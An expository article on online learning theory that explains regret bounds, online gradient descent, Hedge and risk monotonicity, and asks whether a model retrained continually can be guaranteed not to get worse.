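# Online learning regret and safety constraints: can a continually updated model be guaranteed not to degrade?

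## Online learning and regret

Online learning is the branch of machine learning that studies models that keep updating while in use. The model acts on each piece of data as it arrives and uses the outcome in its next update. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, uses a fast commercial version of this cycle to retrain its coding model on users' responses, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that an update may come out "worse than the previous one in unexpected ways". This raises the question of whether any way of updating can guarantee that a new version is no worse than the last. The standard guarantee in online learning theory is a bound on regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

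### Learning in rounds

In ordinary machine learning, engineers collect a training set, fit a model to it and apply the model to new cases. The lecture notes for MIT's *6.7900 Fall 2024* (2024) list the assumptions this relies on: all the training data are available at the start, every data point is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and the test cases come from that same distribution. Online learning relaxes all of these assumptions. The model is tested on each new case by predicting the answer, and it trains on that case once the answer is known.

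The theory describes this as a game of T rounds. In round t:

1. The learner chooses xₜ, which may be one option from a menu or a setting of a model's parameters.
2. The environment reveals a loss function ℓₜ, and the learner pays ℓₜ(xₜ).
3. The learner updates its choice to xₜ₊₁.

A loss is a number that measures how badly a round went. A spam filter, for example, might incur a loss of 1 for a misfiled email and 0 for a correct one. When the learner chooses from a list of options, losses are usually restricted to the range from 0 to 1. Some limit of this kind is necessary. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, points out that if losses were unlimited, an adversary could shrink their scale at every step, so that the learner never recovers from its first mistake. The set of options also needs limits or structure. If it were infinite and had no structure, the adversary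 could assign a high loss to every option the learner tries while keeping the loss of some untried option at zero.

The feedback a learner receives after each round matters a great deal. Under full-information feedback, it sees what every option would have lost, while under bandit feedback (named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit") it sees only the loss of the option it took. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi's foreword to the 2026 edition of Orabona (2019), *Online Learning*, illustrates the difference with a classifier that must choose among ten labels. If the environment reveals the correct label, the learner can work out the loss for all ten; if it reveals only "right" or "wrong", a wrong answer leaves nine candidates. Feedback can be even more limited, as with a spam filter whose users comment only on the emails that reach the inbox. A chatbot that collects ratings is close to the bandit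 case, since people rate only the answer they received.

The remaining part of the setup is how the losses are generated. In the stochastic setting they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, while in the adversarial setting they may form any bounded sequence. Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, lets the sequence be deterministic, random or adapted to the learner's own behaviour. A guarantee that holds in the adversarial setting therefore covers deliberate opponents, such as a spammer who studies the filter, as well as seasonal change, changing tastes among users and bad luck.

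The field has several other names, including "prediction with expert advice" and "individual-sequence prediction". The notes *Low-Regret Learning* (2012) object mildly to "on-line learning", because an algorithm can learn online without aiming at low regret. This matters in practice because retraining a model every day does not by itself give it any of the guarantees below, which are proved for particular update rules.

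### What regret measures

Total loss is a poor measure of a learner when the data can be anything. An adversary can wait for the learner's answer to each yes-or-no question and then declare the opposite true, which makes any learner wrong every time. A fair measure has to account for how hard the sequence was to predict.

Orabona arrives at one through a guessing game. Each round an adversary picks a secret number yₜ between 0 and 1, the player guesses xₜ, and the player pays the squared error (xₜ − yₜ)². Suppose for a moment that the numbers come from a fixed distribution. Someone who knew that distribution would guess its mean every time and pay its variance σ² per round on average. So it makes sense to score a player by total loss minus σ²T. Since the mean is also the best fixed guess, the same score is the player's expected total minus that of the best fixed guess. Now drop the assumption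 about the distribution and keep the score. The result is regret. Against a comparator u, meaning any fixed choice that the learner could have made in every round, it is

Regret(u) = [ℓ₁(x₁) + … + ℓ_T(x_T)] − [ℓ₁(u) + … + ℓ_T(u)].

"Regret" without further qualification means regret against the best such u, the one with the smallest total loss. No one knows which u that is until the last round is over. Hazan defines regret as the largest value over all permitted loss sequences, so a bound of 100 means that no sequence can force regret above 100.

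A small example has two options, A and B, and five rounds.

| Round | Loss of A | Loss of B | Learner picks | Learner pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | A | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | A | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | B | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | A | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | B | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.9 | 1.6 | | 2.3 |

The best fixed choice is B, with a total loss of 1.6, so the regret is 2.3 − 1.6 = 0.7. Against A it is 0.4. The learner therefore did worse than either option alone, although its choices were reasonable, as explained below. Regret can also be negative. A learner that took the lower-loss option every round would have a total loss of 0.9 and a regret of −0.7. Because the comparator must keep the same choice while the learner can switch, it is a weaker benchmark than it sounds when the data drift and no single choice is good throughout.

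An algorithm has the "no-regret" property if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that its average regret per round tends to zero or below. The name is a little misleading, because an algorithm with total regret of √T has the property even though that total grows without limit.

According to Orabona, the statistician Leonard Savage introduced the idea of regret in 1951, in a review of a book by Abraham Wald, but disliked the word "regret", which seems to have come from John Milnor the same year. In 1957 James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games and gave a randomised algorithm whose average regret tends to zero.

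### Follow the leader, and how it fails

The picks in the table came from a rule called follow the leader, which chooses the option with the lowest total loss so far. After round 2, for instance, A's total was 0.8 and B's was 0.7, so the learner moved to B. The MIT notes present the rule as ordinary model fitting repeated every round, choosing the parameters with the smallest loss on all past data. A team that retrains from scratch on everything collected so far and ships the best fit is using this rule.

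Sometimes that works very well. In the guessing game, the leader is the average of the numbers seen so far, and Orabona proves that the regret is at most 4 + 4 ln T for any sequence, or about 41 after 10,000 rounds. The proof uses the fact that one new number can move an average over t numbers by at most about 1/t, and the sum of these movements grows only logarithmically, so it doesn't need to assume that the future resembles the past.

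With linear losses, the best point in hindsight can jump from one end of the range to the other every round. Suppose the learner chooses points in [−1, 1] and the loss in round t is a slope times the chosen point, with slopes −0.5, 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. The learner starts at 0 and has no loss in round 1. The slopes now add up to −0.5, so the best point in hindsight is 1, and the learner moves there. Round 2 has slope 1, so its loss is 1. The slopes now add up to 0.5, so the learner moves to −1, and the slope of −1 in round 3 gives it another loss of 1. This pattern repeats, so after T rounds follow the leader has a total loss of T − 1, while the fixed choice 0 has a total loss of 0.

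Shalev-Shwartz attributes the failure to instability, since adding a single loss to a long history moves the prediction from one end of the interval to the other. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013), by Steven de Rooij and colleagues, gives an example of the same problem with just two options. One has losses ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other has 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. In each round after the first, the leader is the option about to lose 1, even though each option by itself loses only about half the time.

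The rule can still work well. The same paper bounds the rule's regret by the number of times one option overtakes another for the lead, and reports experiments in which many algorithms that were more sophisticated did significantly worse. When one option is clearly better and the data are stable, the lead soon stops changing. But there is no way to know beforehand that the data will be like this.

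### Online gradient descent

One remedy is to move a little at a time. Suppose that the choices form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two choices stays inside the set, and that every loss function is convex, or bowl-shaped. The gradient gₜ of the loss at xₜ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Online gradient descent takes a step of size η (the learning rate) the other way and, if this leads out of the set, returns to the nearest point inside:

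xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − ηgₜ),

where Π stands for that return, known as projection. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) traces the method to work by Martin Zinkevich. It looks like the stochastic gradient descent that trains neural networks, except that here the loss functions may change in any way from round to round.

Let D be the diameter of the set, the largest distance between two of its points, and let L be an upper bound on the length of any gradient. Then the regret after T rounds is at most DL√T. The proof, which follows Orabona, tracks the squared distance between the learner and any fixed comparator u in the set.

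Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point inside the set, so

‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − ηgₜ − u‖².

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives

‖xₜ − u‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, xₜ − u⟩ + η²‖gₜ‖²,

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. A convex function lies above its tangents, and therefore

ℓₜ(xₜ) − ℓₜ(u) ≤ ⟨gₜ, xₜ − u⟩.

Putting these together, replacing ‖gₜ‖ by its limit L and solving for the excess loss of one round yields

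ℓₜ(xₜ) − ℓₜ(u) ≤ (‖xₜ − u‖² − ‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖²) / 2η + ηL²/2.

Now add up all T rounds. Every squared distance except the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. The first is at most D², and the last only lowers the total, so

Regret(u) ≤ D²/2η + ηL²T/2.

As η increases, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Setting η = D/(L√T) makes each term equal to DL√T/2, so their sum is DL√T.

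The argument makes no assumption about where the losses come from. It works because a round in which the learner does much worse than u also moves the learner closer to u, and the distance to u cannot fall below zero.

On the sequence where follow the leader failed, D is 2 and L is 1, so the prescribed learning rate for 10,000 rounds is 0.02. The learner starts at 0, moves to 0.01, and then alternates between −0.01 and 0.01, incurring a loss of 0.01 in each round after the first. Its total loss is about 100, compared with a guarantee of 200 and a loss of 9,999 for follow the leader.

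The learning rate above depends on T, which nobody knows for a system meant to run indefinitely. Shalev-Shwartz describes a simple solution called the doubling trick, which runs the algorithm for 1 round, then restarts it for 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time with the learning rate that suits the length of the block. This multiplies the bound by about 3.4, but the bound still grows as √T. A learning rate that shrinks like 1/√t also works when the set of choices is bounded.

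Convexity is the most limiting assumption in practice. The loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its weights, so the theorem does not cover the training of a large model. Orabona warns that good results on benchmark data cannot replace a proof, because a fixed dataset is not adversarial. His example is Adam, a training method that was already widely used in 2018, when researchers found loss sequences that make it fail.

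### Hedge

A finite set of options is not convex, and a learner that picks from such a set by a deterministic rule cannot guarantee sublinear regret. The argument goes back to Thomas Cover. With two options, an adversary can give loss 1 to whichever the learner picks and 0 to the other. After T rounds the learner's total loss is T. The losses of the two options also add up to T, so the better one has lost at most T/2, and the regret is at least T/2.

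Randomising makes the problem convex again, provided the adversary must set each round's losses before the learner randomly draws its option. The adversary may know the probabilities and all earlier draws. The learner in effect chooses a vector of probabilities, and its expected loss is the average of the options' losses weighted by those probabilities.

Hedge is the standard algorithm for this case. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) credits it to Vovk in 1990 and to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994, while de Rooij and colleagues cite Freund and Schapire (1997). Each of the K options starts with probability 1/K. After every round, the algorithm multiplies each option's probability by exp(−η × its loss) and rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. If an option keeps doing worse than the others, its probability shrinks exponentially but never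 reaches zero, so it can still recover later. As η goes to infinity, Hedge becomes follow the leader.

The simple analysis in that textbook bounds the expected regret by √(2T ln K). With 10 options and 10,000 rounds this is about 215. A sharper analysis halves it. Orabona's version of the bound is proportional to the largest absolute value that a loss can take. Subtracting ½ from every loss changes neither the probabilities nor the regret, but it turns losses between 0 and 1 into losses between −½ and ½, and so the bound becomes

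√(T ln K / 2).

With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 107, or 0.011 per round. The learning rate is 0.043, so the probability of an option with loss 1 falls by about 4 per cent relative to that of an option with loss 0. The number of options enters the bound only through its logarithm, so increasing it from 10 to 1,000 raises the bound from 107 to 186. With 10 options and a million rounds, the bound rises to about 1,070, but the average per round falls to 0.001.

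An option can be anything that produces a loss, including an entire non-convex neural network. For example, the options could be ten versions of a language model. But Hedge needs full information, so someone would have to run and score all ten versions on every request.

The figure of 107 bounds an average over the learner's random choices, and a single run may do worse. *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) cites a companion result for single runs: with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of Hedge is of order √(T ln(K/δ)). The same paper also covers bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the loss of the option it took. Exp3, an adaptation of Hedge to this setting, has expected regret of order √(TK ln K), which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Compared with Hedge, there is an extra factor of √K, a little over 3 for ten options. This factor arises because the learner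 can only discover how a neglected option is doing by taking it, and sometimes that option is doing badly.

### Why nothing beats the square root

In the adversarial setting, a cleverer algorithm cannot make regret grow more slowly, as an example with coin flips shows.

In the earlier example on the interval [−1, 1], suppose a fair coin sets each slope to 1 or −1. The learner chooses its point before each flip, so its expected loss is zero in every round, whatever its algorithm. The comparator is the best fixed point chosen after the last flip. The difference between the number of heads and the number of tails is typically of order √T, or about 80 for 10,000 flips. The best fixed point is whichever end of the interval gives the lower total loss, and that loss is minus the difference. The learner's expected regret is therefore about 80, and at least one sequence of flips must produce regret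 at least as large as this average.

Orabona proves more generally that, for any algorithm, any bounded convex set of diameter D and any limit L on the gradients, some sequence of linear losses forces a regret of at least (√2/4)DL√T. The upper bound for online gradient descent is less than three times this, so only the constant can be improved. For a finite set of options, the refined analysis of Hedge likewise matches the known lower bound.

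No strategy could have done better on average than the learner's in the coin game. All of its regret comes from comparing it with a choice made after the results were known. A regret bound must therefore always allow for some luck in the comparator's result.

Stochastic data can make regret smaller if one option is better than the rest by a clear margin. The coin game is also stochastic, but its fair coins never provide such a margin. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) studies Hedge with a learning rate that shrinks over time. If the losses are independent draws and the best of M options beats the runner-up by Δ per round on average, the expected loss in excess of the best option is at most (4 ln M + 25)/Δ, however long the game lasts. For ten options and a margin of 0.1, this bound is about 342. The paper's worst-case bound after T rounds is √(T ln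 M), which stays below 342 until roughly round 51,000 and reaches about 1,500 after a million rounds. Both bounds hold for the same algorithm, which can be run without knowing which kind of data will arrive.

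## What "does not degrade" can mean, and what low regret implies

A regret bound limits how far a learner's total loss after T rounds can exceed a comparator's. People who want a model not to degrade may mean this, or they may mean that each new version will be as good as the last, or that no group of users will get worse answers. An algorithm can meet one of these requirements and fail the others.

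### Five meanings

A baseline is a trusted model or policy, fixed in advance for the whole run, that the learner should not do worse than. The incumbent is the version in use when someone considers an update, so it changes with every release.

Write b for the baseline, xₜ for the version in use in round t, and Fₜ(x) for the expected loss of version x on a new case from the distribution that produces the data in round t. "Does not degrade" can then mean that:

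- the learner's average loss over the whole run is no higher than the baseline's;
- the learner's total loss is no higher than the baseline's after every round, and not only after the last one;
- each new version is no worse than the incumbent on the same data, so that Fₜ(xₜ₊₁) ≤ Fₜ(xₜ);
- no slice gets worse, where a slice is a predefined part of the cases, such as one language or patient group, that the developer scores separately (in the strictest form, no individual case gets worse);
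- the error itself never rises, even if the data change, so that Fₜ₊₁(xₜ₊₁) ≤ Fₜ(xₜ).

If the distribution never changes and the first version is the baseline, these demands differ mainly in strength. An update that makes no individual case worse makes no slice worse, and if the slices together cover all the cases, it cannot raise the expected loss either. If a learner makes only such updates, its expected total loss never exceeds the baseline's, so neither does its expected average loss. But if the distribution that produces the data changes over time, which is called drift, a new version can beat the incumbent on today's cases while both do worse than the incumbent did last month.

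### Average loss

Suppose that an algorithm's regret after T rounds is at most R_T against every comparator in some set, and that the baseline b belongs to that set. Then the bound holds for b in particular:

[ℓ₁(x₁) + … + ℓ_T(x_T)] − [ℓ₁(b) + … + ℓ_T(b)] ≤ R_T.

Dividing by T gives

learner's average loss ≤ baseline's average loss + R_T/T.

Statisticians call a result of this form non-inferiority, which means "not worse by more than a stated margin". For Hedge with ten options and 10,000 rounds, the margin is 0.011. If the baseline misfiles 5 per cent of emails, the learner's expected error rate over the run is at most about 6.1 per cent. With K options, Hedge needs ln K/(2ε²) rounds to reach a margin of ε. For ten options, that is about 11,500 rounds for a margin of 0.01 and about 1.15 million for 0.001.

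The result depends on the baseline being among the comparators. Shalev-Shwartz points out that the set the learner chooses from can differ from the set the analyst measures regret against, so it is necessary to check that the second set includes the baseline. With Hedge, the developer can add the baseline to the list of options, and an eleventh option raises the bound from 107 to about 110. With online gradient descent, the comparators are parameter settings of one model, so they do not include an older system with a different design.

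Regret also uses the loss the baseline would have had on the cases the learner received. This comparison is fair if the learner's choices don't affect later cases. But if bad answers drive away users with easy questions, the baseline would have received an easier sequence, and we can infer little from low regret about how the baseline would have performed on that sequence. Gibson and Acharya (2025), in *Regret Analysis*, name this as a basic difference between online regression and control, since the inputs at time t depend on earlier parameter estimates only in control.

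The regret theorem also requires bounded losses, the right kind of feedback, and either convexity or randomisation. The loss must measure the harm that people want to avoid, since the theorem limits only that loss.

### Bad stretches and lost gains

The margin of 0.011 applies to the average over the whole run. Suppose the baseline is one of ten options and never errs, while the other nine err every time. Hedge, with its learning rate set for 10,000 rounds, starts by choosing the baseline with probability 0.1. Its expected loss is about 51 in the first 100 rounds and about 3 in the remaining 9,900. Its average excess loss per round over the baseline is 0.005 for the whole run, well within the guarantee, but 0.51 for the first 100 rounds.

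Algorithms with a shrinking learning rate, or with the doubling trick, have a regret bound that holds after every round t. They therefore approximately meet the requirement that total loss never exceed the baseline's, with an allowance that grows like √t. In the adversarial setting, no learner can reduce this allowance to zero unless it always copies the baseline, because the first time it departs, its choice may lose 1 while the baseline loses 0.

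Bad stretches can also come later. A learner that matches a perfect comparator in 9,900 rounds and fails completely in 100 consecutive ones has a regret of 100, which is within Hedge's bound of 107. Over a million rounds, a complete failure could last ten times as long and still be within the bound. A longer run therefore allows more failed rounds, even though they make up a smaller share of the total. If even one of these failures is irreversible, later successes may not make up for it.

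A learner can also gain a lead over the baseline and then lose it. Suppose Hedge has two options, the baseline and an alternative. The alternative's loss is 0.1 lower than the baseline's in each of the first 5,000 rounds and 0.1 higher in each of the last 5,000. Hedge gradually moves to the alternative, and halfway through, its expected total loss is about 471 lower than the baseline's. It then keeps more than 90 per cent of its probability on the alternative until about round 9,070, because the alternative still has the lower total loss. By the end the lead is gone and the regret is zero against both options. Hedge's expected total loss was never above the baseline's, yet Hedge did worse than the baseline in every round of the second half.

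### Slices, single cases and absolute error

The 100 failures need not be consecutive. They could be all the requests in one language that makes up 1 per cent of the traffic. Regret can even be negative then. If the learner's loss is 0.02 lower than the baseline's on each of the other 9,900 requests, its total loss is 198 lower on those requests and at most 100 higher on the minority language, so its regret to the baseline is −98 or lower. Detecting the problem would require scoring each slice of the traffic separately.

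It is even harder to guarantee that no individual case gets worse. An update that lowers the error rate from 10 to 8 per cent improves the model on average. But if the new errors fall on entirely different cases from the old ones, the updated model gets 8 per cent of all cases wrong that the old model got right.

Absolute error can rise even when regret is low, because regret leaves out the difficulty of the data. If every option has a loss of 0.1 in the first half of a run and 0.2 in the second, every learner's error doubles whatever its update rule, even though its regret is zero.

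Absolute error can be limited if one of the comparators is always right. Shalev-Shwartz calls this the realizable case and describes an algorithm for it called Halving, which predicts by majority vote among the rules that have agreed with every answer so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. With 1,024 rules, the algorithm can therefore make at most ten mistakes, however long it runs, though the tenth may come after thousands of correct predictions.

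### Frozen models and algorithmic stability

A model that is never updated meets every requirement on the list except the last. If it is also the baseline, its average loss, cumulative loss and result on every single case equal the baseline's by definition. But it has regret against any better option. If another option's loss is 0.1 lower per round, the frozen model's regret against it is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

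In *The Interplay Between Stability and Regret in Online Learning*, Saha, Jain and Tewari call an algorithm stable if the distances between its successive choices, added up over all rounds, grow more slowly than T. An algorithm that never changes its choice is perfectly stable, so stability alone cannot ensure low regret. It must be combined with progress, which they measure by forward regret, the regret that the algorithm would have if it could update on each loss before incurring it, so that it incurs ℓₜ(xₜ₊₁) instead of ℓₜ(xₜ).

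The connection follows from splitting one round's excess loss into two parts:

ℓₜ(xₜ) − ℓₜ(u) = [ℓₜ(xₜ) − ℓₜ(xₜ₊₁)] + [ℓₜ(xₜ₊₁) − ℓₜ(u)].

If moving a distance d changes a loss by at most L × d, then the first bracket is at most L times the distance between xₜ and xₜ₊₁. Summed over all rounds, regret is at most the forward regret plus L times the total movement. A frozen model has no movement, but its forward regret can grow linearly with the number of rounds. For follow the leader, a lemma by Hannan, which Orabona proves, implies that forward regret is never positive, so all of its regret comes from movement. On the alternating slopes where it failed, it moved a distance of 2 in almost every round.

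Online gradient descent moves the learner by at most ηL per round, or 0.02 in the earlier example. A single update can therefore raise the loss on any case by at most ηL², also 0.02, provided that L bounds the gradients for that case too. This is the closest the standard theory comes to a guarantee about each new version, but it is weak because small increases can add up. In the example, 100 updates in the same direction can move the learner from one end of its range to the other, which can raise the loss by 2, the largest possible amount.

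Saha and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with low regret can be turned into a stable one that still has low regret, though the regret may grow faster. The construction groups the losses into batches and gives the original algorithm only the average of each batch, so the new algorithm updates less often.

### Which version the guarantee covers

Regret describes a whole sequence of versions, each of which faced only one case, but a developer usually wants to know how one particular version will do on new cases. When all the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the developer can use a technique called online-to-batch conversion to get an answer.

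Write F(x) for the expected loss of version x on a new case. Version xₜ depends only on the cases before round t, so case t is a fresh test of it, and the expected result of that test is F(xₜ). Averaging over all rounds gives

average of F(x₁), …, F(x_T) − F(b) ≤ R_T/T,

where the left-hand side is an expectation over the random data. If someone now picks one of the T versions uniformly at random, its expected loss equals that average, and so it is within R_T/T of the baseline's. If F is convex, the developer can instead average the parameters of all the versions, because a convex function at an average point is no higher than the average of its values. *Fast Minimization of Expected Logarithmic Loss via Stochastic Dual Averaging* (2023) states the bound for this average after every round t, with a margin of R_t/t. For convex losses with bounded gradients the margin shrinks like 1/√T, which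 matches the known lower bound, as *Optimistic Online-to-Batch Conversions for Accelerated Convergence and Universality* (2025) notes. For neural networks, which lack this convexity, the theorem supports only the random pick.

These are statements about expectations. Orabona also gives a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for losses between 0 and 1. This version adds a term of 2√(2 ln(2/δ)/T). For 10,000 cases and 95 per cent confidence, the added term is 0.054, about five times the margin of 0.011 from Hedge's regret.

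A team would normally deploy the latest version, but the conversion does not cover it. The latest version counts for only 1/T of the average, so it can be very bad without much effect on the bound. With a margin of 0.011, at most about 11 per cent of the versions can, in expectation, have an expected loss more than 0.1 above the best comparator's, but these could be the most recent ones.

Some methods do give a guarantee for the last version. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) singles out a 2019 method by Ashok Cutkosky that works with any online learner. It computes each gradient at a running average of the learner's points, and that average is also the version it releases. Orabona describes this as a small change to the algorithm, but an ordinary update rule without it does not have the guarantee. A margin that shrinks with t also does not mean that each release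 is better than the one before. Risk monotonicity is the separate question of whether expected loss falls steadily as data accumulate.

A developer could also test the versions and pick one by its score. *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues, 2026) studies how to do this without ever being worse than a random pick. Suppose each of two versions has answered one fresh case, independently of the other. If exactly one was right, the rule picks that version, and otherwise it tosses a coin. The expected accuracy then exceeds that of a random pick by half the squared difference between the two accuracies. For accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7, this gives 0.82 instead of 0.80. The scores must come from fresh cases, because if later versions depend on earlier scores, every other rule is sometimes worse than a random pick.

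Bhaskara and colleagues also prove that no rule can always do at least as well as both of two different fixed ways of choosing. For updates, the most important fixed policy is always keeping the incumbent. Suppose a rule releases the candidate, the updated version up for release, after some pattern of test results. If both accuracies lie strictly between 0 and 1, the same pattern can also occur by chance when the candidate is worse, and the rule then has lower expected accuracy than always keeping the incumbent. So the only rule that is never worse in expectation, whatever the two accuracies are, is one that never releases anything, and any useful test has to tolerate some risk of a bad release.

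### What control engineers ask for

Control engineers have worked since the 1950s on systems that adjust their own parameters while running. Gibson and Acharya recall that an experimental X-15 aircraft crashed in 1967 while using an "adaptive" controller that relied on heuristic tuning, and that decades of work on robust adaptive control followed. They say the field has two goals, which are to keep all the system's states and parameters bounded and to make the error at each instant tend to zero, or at least to a small range. The total loss over a run is not the main concern. "Stable" also has a different meaning in this field, where it describes the behaviour of the physical system rather than the size of the parameter updates.

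One of their theorems shows what such a guarantee looks like for a learner. A model predicts a number from an input zₜ by a weighted sum, and its error in round t is eₜ. Some fixed setting of the weights is assumed to give the right answer every time. The learner uses gradient descent with a learning rate that depends on the size of the input, for example 1/(1 + ‖zₜ‖²). Let Vₜ be the squared distance between the current weights and the correct ones. Each update then reduces this distance by at least

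eₜ²/(1 + ‖zₜ‖²).

Since Vₜ cannot fall below zero, the squared errors have a finite sum, so the error tends to zero. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the weights start at a distance of 1 from the correct ones, the squared errors add up to at most 2. The error then exceeds 0.1 in a total of fewer than 200 rounds, however long the system runs. Under a regret bound of order √T, the number of such rounds may keep growing.

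The stronger result assumes that one setting of the weights is always exactly right. When Gibson and Acharya add a bounded disturbance to the answers and a correction to the update rule, they prove only that the weights and errors stay bounded. Even without the disturbance, the theorem does not limit how long the errors take to become small, and an unfamiliar kind of input late in the run can still produce a large error.

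A bound on regret can imply that a physical system is stable. *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2022) studies linear systems with linear feedback and compares the controller with the best sequence of inputs in hindsight. It proves that if regret grows no faster than T, the system settles back to rest once disturbances stop. This bound is informative because the state of a physical system can grow without limit, and the cost grows with it. When losses lie between 0 and 1, every learner meets the bound.

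The proof requires that a large state always has a large cost. Karapetyan and colleagues give a counterexample in which the cost function discounts the future, so regret can stay low while the state grows out of control. Suppose, for example, that a state grows by 5 per cent per step while the weight on its squared size falls by 10 per cent per step. The weighted cost shrinks by almost 1 per cent per step, but after 100 steps the state is more than 130 times its original size.

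Conversely, stability can imply low regret. *An Online Learning Analysis of Minimax Adaptive Control* (2023) derives sublinear regret from the stability of a particular controller, provided that the disturbances have finite total energy. In general, though, researchers have to prove the two properties separately, as in *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees* (2023), which has one theorem for stability and another for regret.

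### Which meanings follow from a regret bound

| Meaning of "does not degrade" | Does it follow? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss no worse than the baseline's | Yes, within R_T/T | The baseline must be among the comparators |
| Total loss no worse than the baseline's after every round | Only with an allowance | The bound must hold after every round, and the allowance grows like √t |
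| A randomly chosen version no worse than the baseline on new cases | Yes, in expectation, within R_T/T | The cases must be independent draws from one distribution |
| The latest version no worse than the baseline on new cases | No | Requires a modified algorithm or a separate test |
| Each new version no worse than the incumbent | No | Stable algorithms limit the harm from one update, but small losses add up |
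| No slice or individual case made worse | No | Gains elsewhere can hide the loss |
| Absolute error never rising | No | All the comparators may get worse together |
| Bounded states and vanishing error at each instant | Not in general | Some linear systems are stable if their regret is at most linear and the cost reflects the state |

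## Whether more data can make a model worse

A regret bound does not guarantee that each new version of a model is at least as good as the incumbent. The stochastic setting offers the best chance of such a guarantee, because all cases come from one distribution and old data stay as relevant as new data. Even there, a version trained on everything its predecessor saw and some more can be worse. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (Loog, Viering and Mey, 2019) proves this for several standard methods. Most of the researchers and practitioners who discussed the question with Loog and his colleagues had assumed that more data could not make a model worse.

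### Risk monotonicity

The risk of a model is its expected loss on a new case. It depends on the training set, which is random, so let R(n) be the average risk over all possible training sets of n examples. A learner is risk-monotone if

R(n + 1) ≤ R(n).

Loog and colleagues require this to hold for every distribution on a given domain, since developers rarely know which distribution their data comes from. They also distinguish learners that are monotone at every sample size from those that become monotone only after some size N.

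Some ordinary learners are monotone at every sample size. In the guessing game, the average of n independent numbers with variance σ² predicts the next number with an expected squared error of σ² + σ²/n, and this error falls with each new example. A frozen model is also monotone, so a useful result must also guarantee low risk.

### A learner that never stops getting worse

One of the paper's counterexamples is small enough to work out by hand. A model with a single parameter h predicts h × x for an input x, and its loss is the absolute error. The right answer is always 1. One case in ten has x = 1, and the rest have x = 0.1.

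The best choice is h = 1. With it, the model is right on the rare cases and has a loss of 0.9 on the common ones, so its risk is 0.81. With h = 10, the model is right on the common cases but has a loss of 9 on the rare ones, so its risk is 0.90.

The learner uses empirical risk minimisation, so it picks the h with the smallest total loss on the training data, as follow the leader does. Between 1 and 10, raising h by 1 adds 1 to the loss on each rare case and subtracts 0.1 from the loss on each common case. The learner therefore picks h = 1 if at least one-eleventh of its examples are rare, and h = 10 otherwise.

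With 11 examples, the learner chooses the better model if at least one is a rare case. The chance of that is 69 per cent, so the expected risk is 0.838. With 12 examples, it needs at least two rare cases, so the chance falls to 34 per cent and the expected risk rises to 0.869. If the first 11 examples include exactly one rare case and the twelfth is common, the learner switches from the better model to the worse one, and no twelfth example can cause the opposite switch.

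The expected risk then falls to 0.841 at 22 examples and jumps to 0.863 at 23. It rises again at every step from 11m to 11m + 1 examples, however large m is. The rises get smaller, and the one from 1,100 to 1,101 examples is only about 0.002. In the long run, a tenth of the examples are rare. This is more than one-eleventh, so the learner converges to h = 1, the best model, even though its expected risk rises infinitely often along the way.

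Loog and colleagues prove a broader result for linear models that have no constant term and minimise absolute error, squared error or the hinge loss (the loss used in support vector machines). For every sample size, there is a distribution under which one more example raises the expected risk. So when the distribution is unknown, no amount of data can rule out a rise, though the distribution that produces the rise may differ for each sample size.

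With squared error, more data can make a model worse because rare cases can have a large influence on the fit. Suppose that only one case in 100,000 has x = 1 in the example above. A larger sample is more likely to include such a case, and the error it causes in the fit shrinks only slowly as the sample grows. The expected loss rises from 0.00082 with one example to about 0.00101 with 100, and then falls. If the common inputs are ten times smaller and the rare cases rarer still, the loss peaks at about 10,000 examples. Adding a constant term does not always prevent such rises. In the paper's experiments, regularisation, which penalises large parameters, made one monotone learner non-monotone.

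These rises are different from double descent, a temporary peak in error when the number of examples is close to the number of parameters. Robert Duin observed this peak in a linear classifier in 1995, and researchers originally called it "peaking". The error falls again once the sample is well past that size, whereas the model in the worked example has one parameter and its risk still rises after thousands of examples. Another effect, "dipping", can occur when a classifier trains on one loss but is scored on another, so that its error can be lowest at some finite sample size. The worked example uses the same loss for both, so dipping does not explain its rise either.

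### Why a falling bound is not enough

Many theorems in learning theory's PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework limit how far a trained model's risk can exceed that of the best model in its class. The limit typically shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, but the actual risk can rise and fall within that limit as n grows.

Li, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework*, convert such a limit into a full probability distribution. For M possible rules and n examples, they set the probability that the excess error is at most ε to

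1 − 2M exp(−nε²/2)

wherever this is positive and ε is below its largest possible value. They prove that the distribution moves steadily towards zero as n grows, and they treat some infinite classes of rules in a similar way. This gives a fuller picture of how the worst case improves with data, but it does not describe the actual error of a learner. With a million rules and 150 examples, for instance, the distribution rules out any excess error below 0.44, which a real learner could easily achieve.

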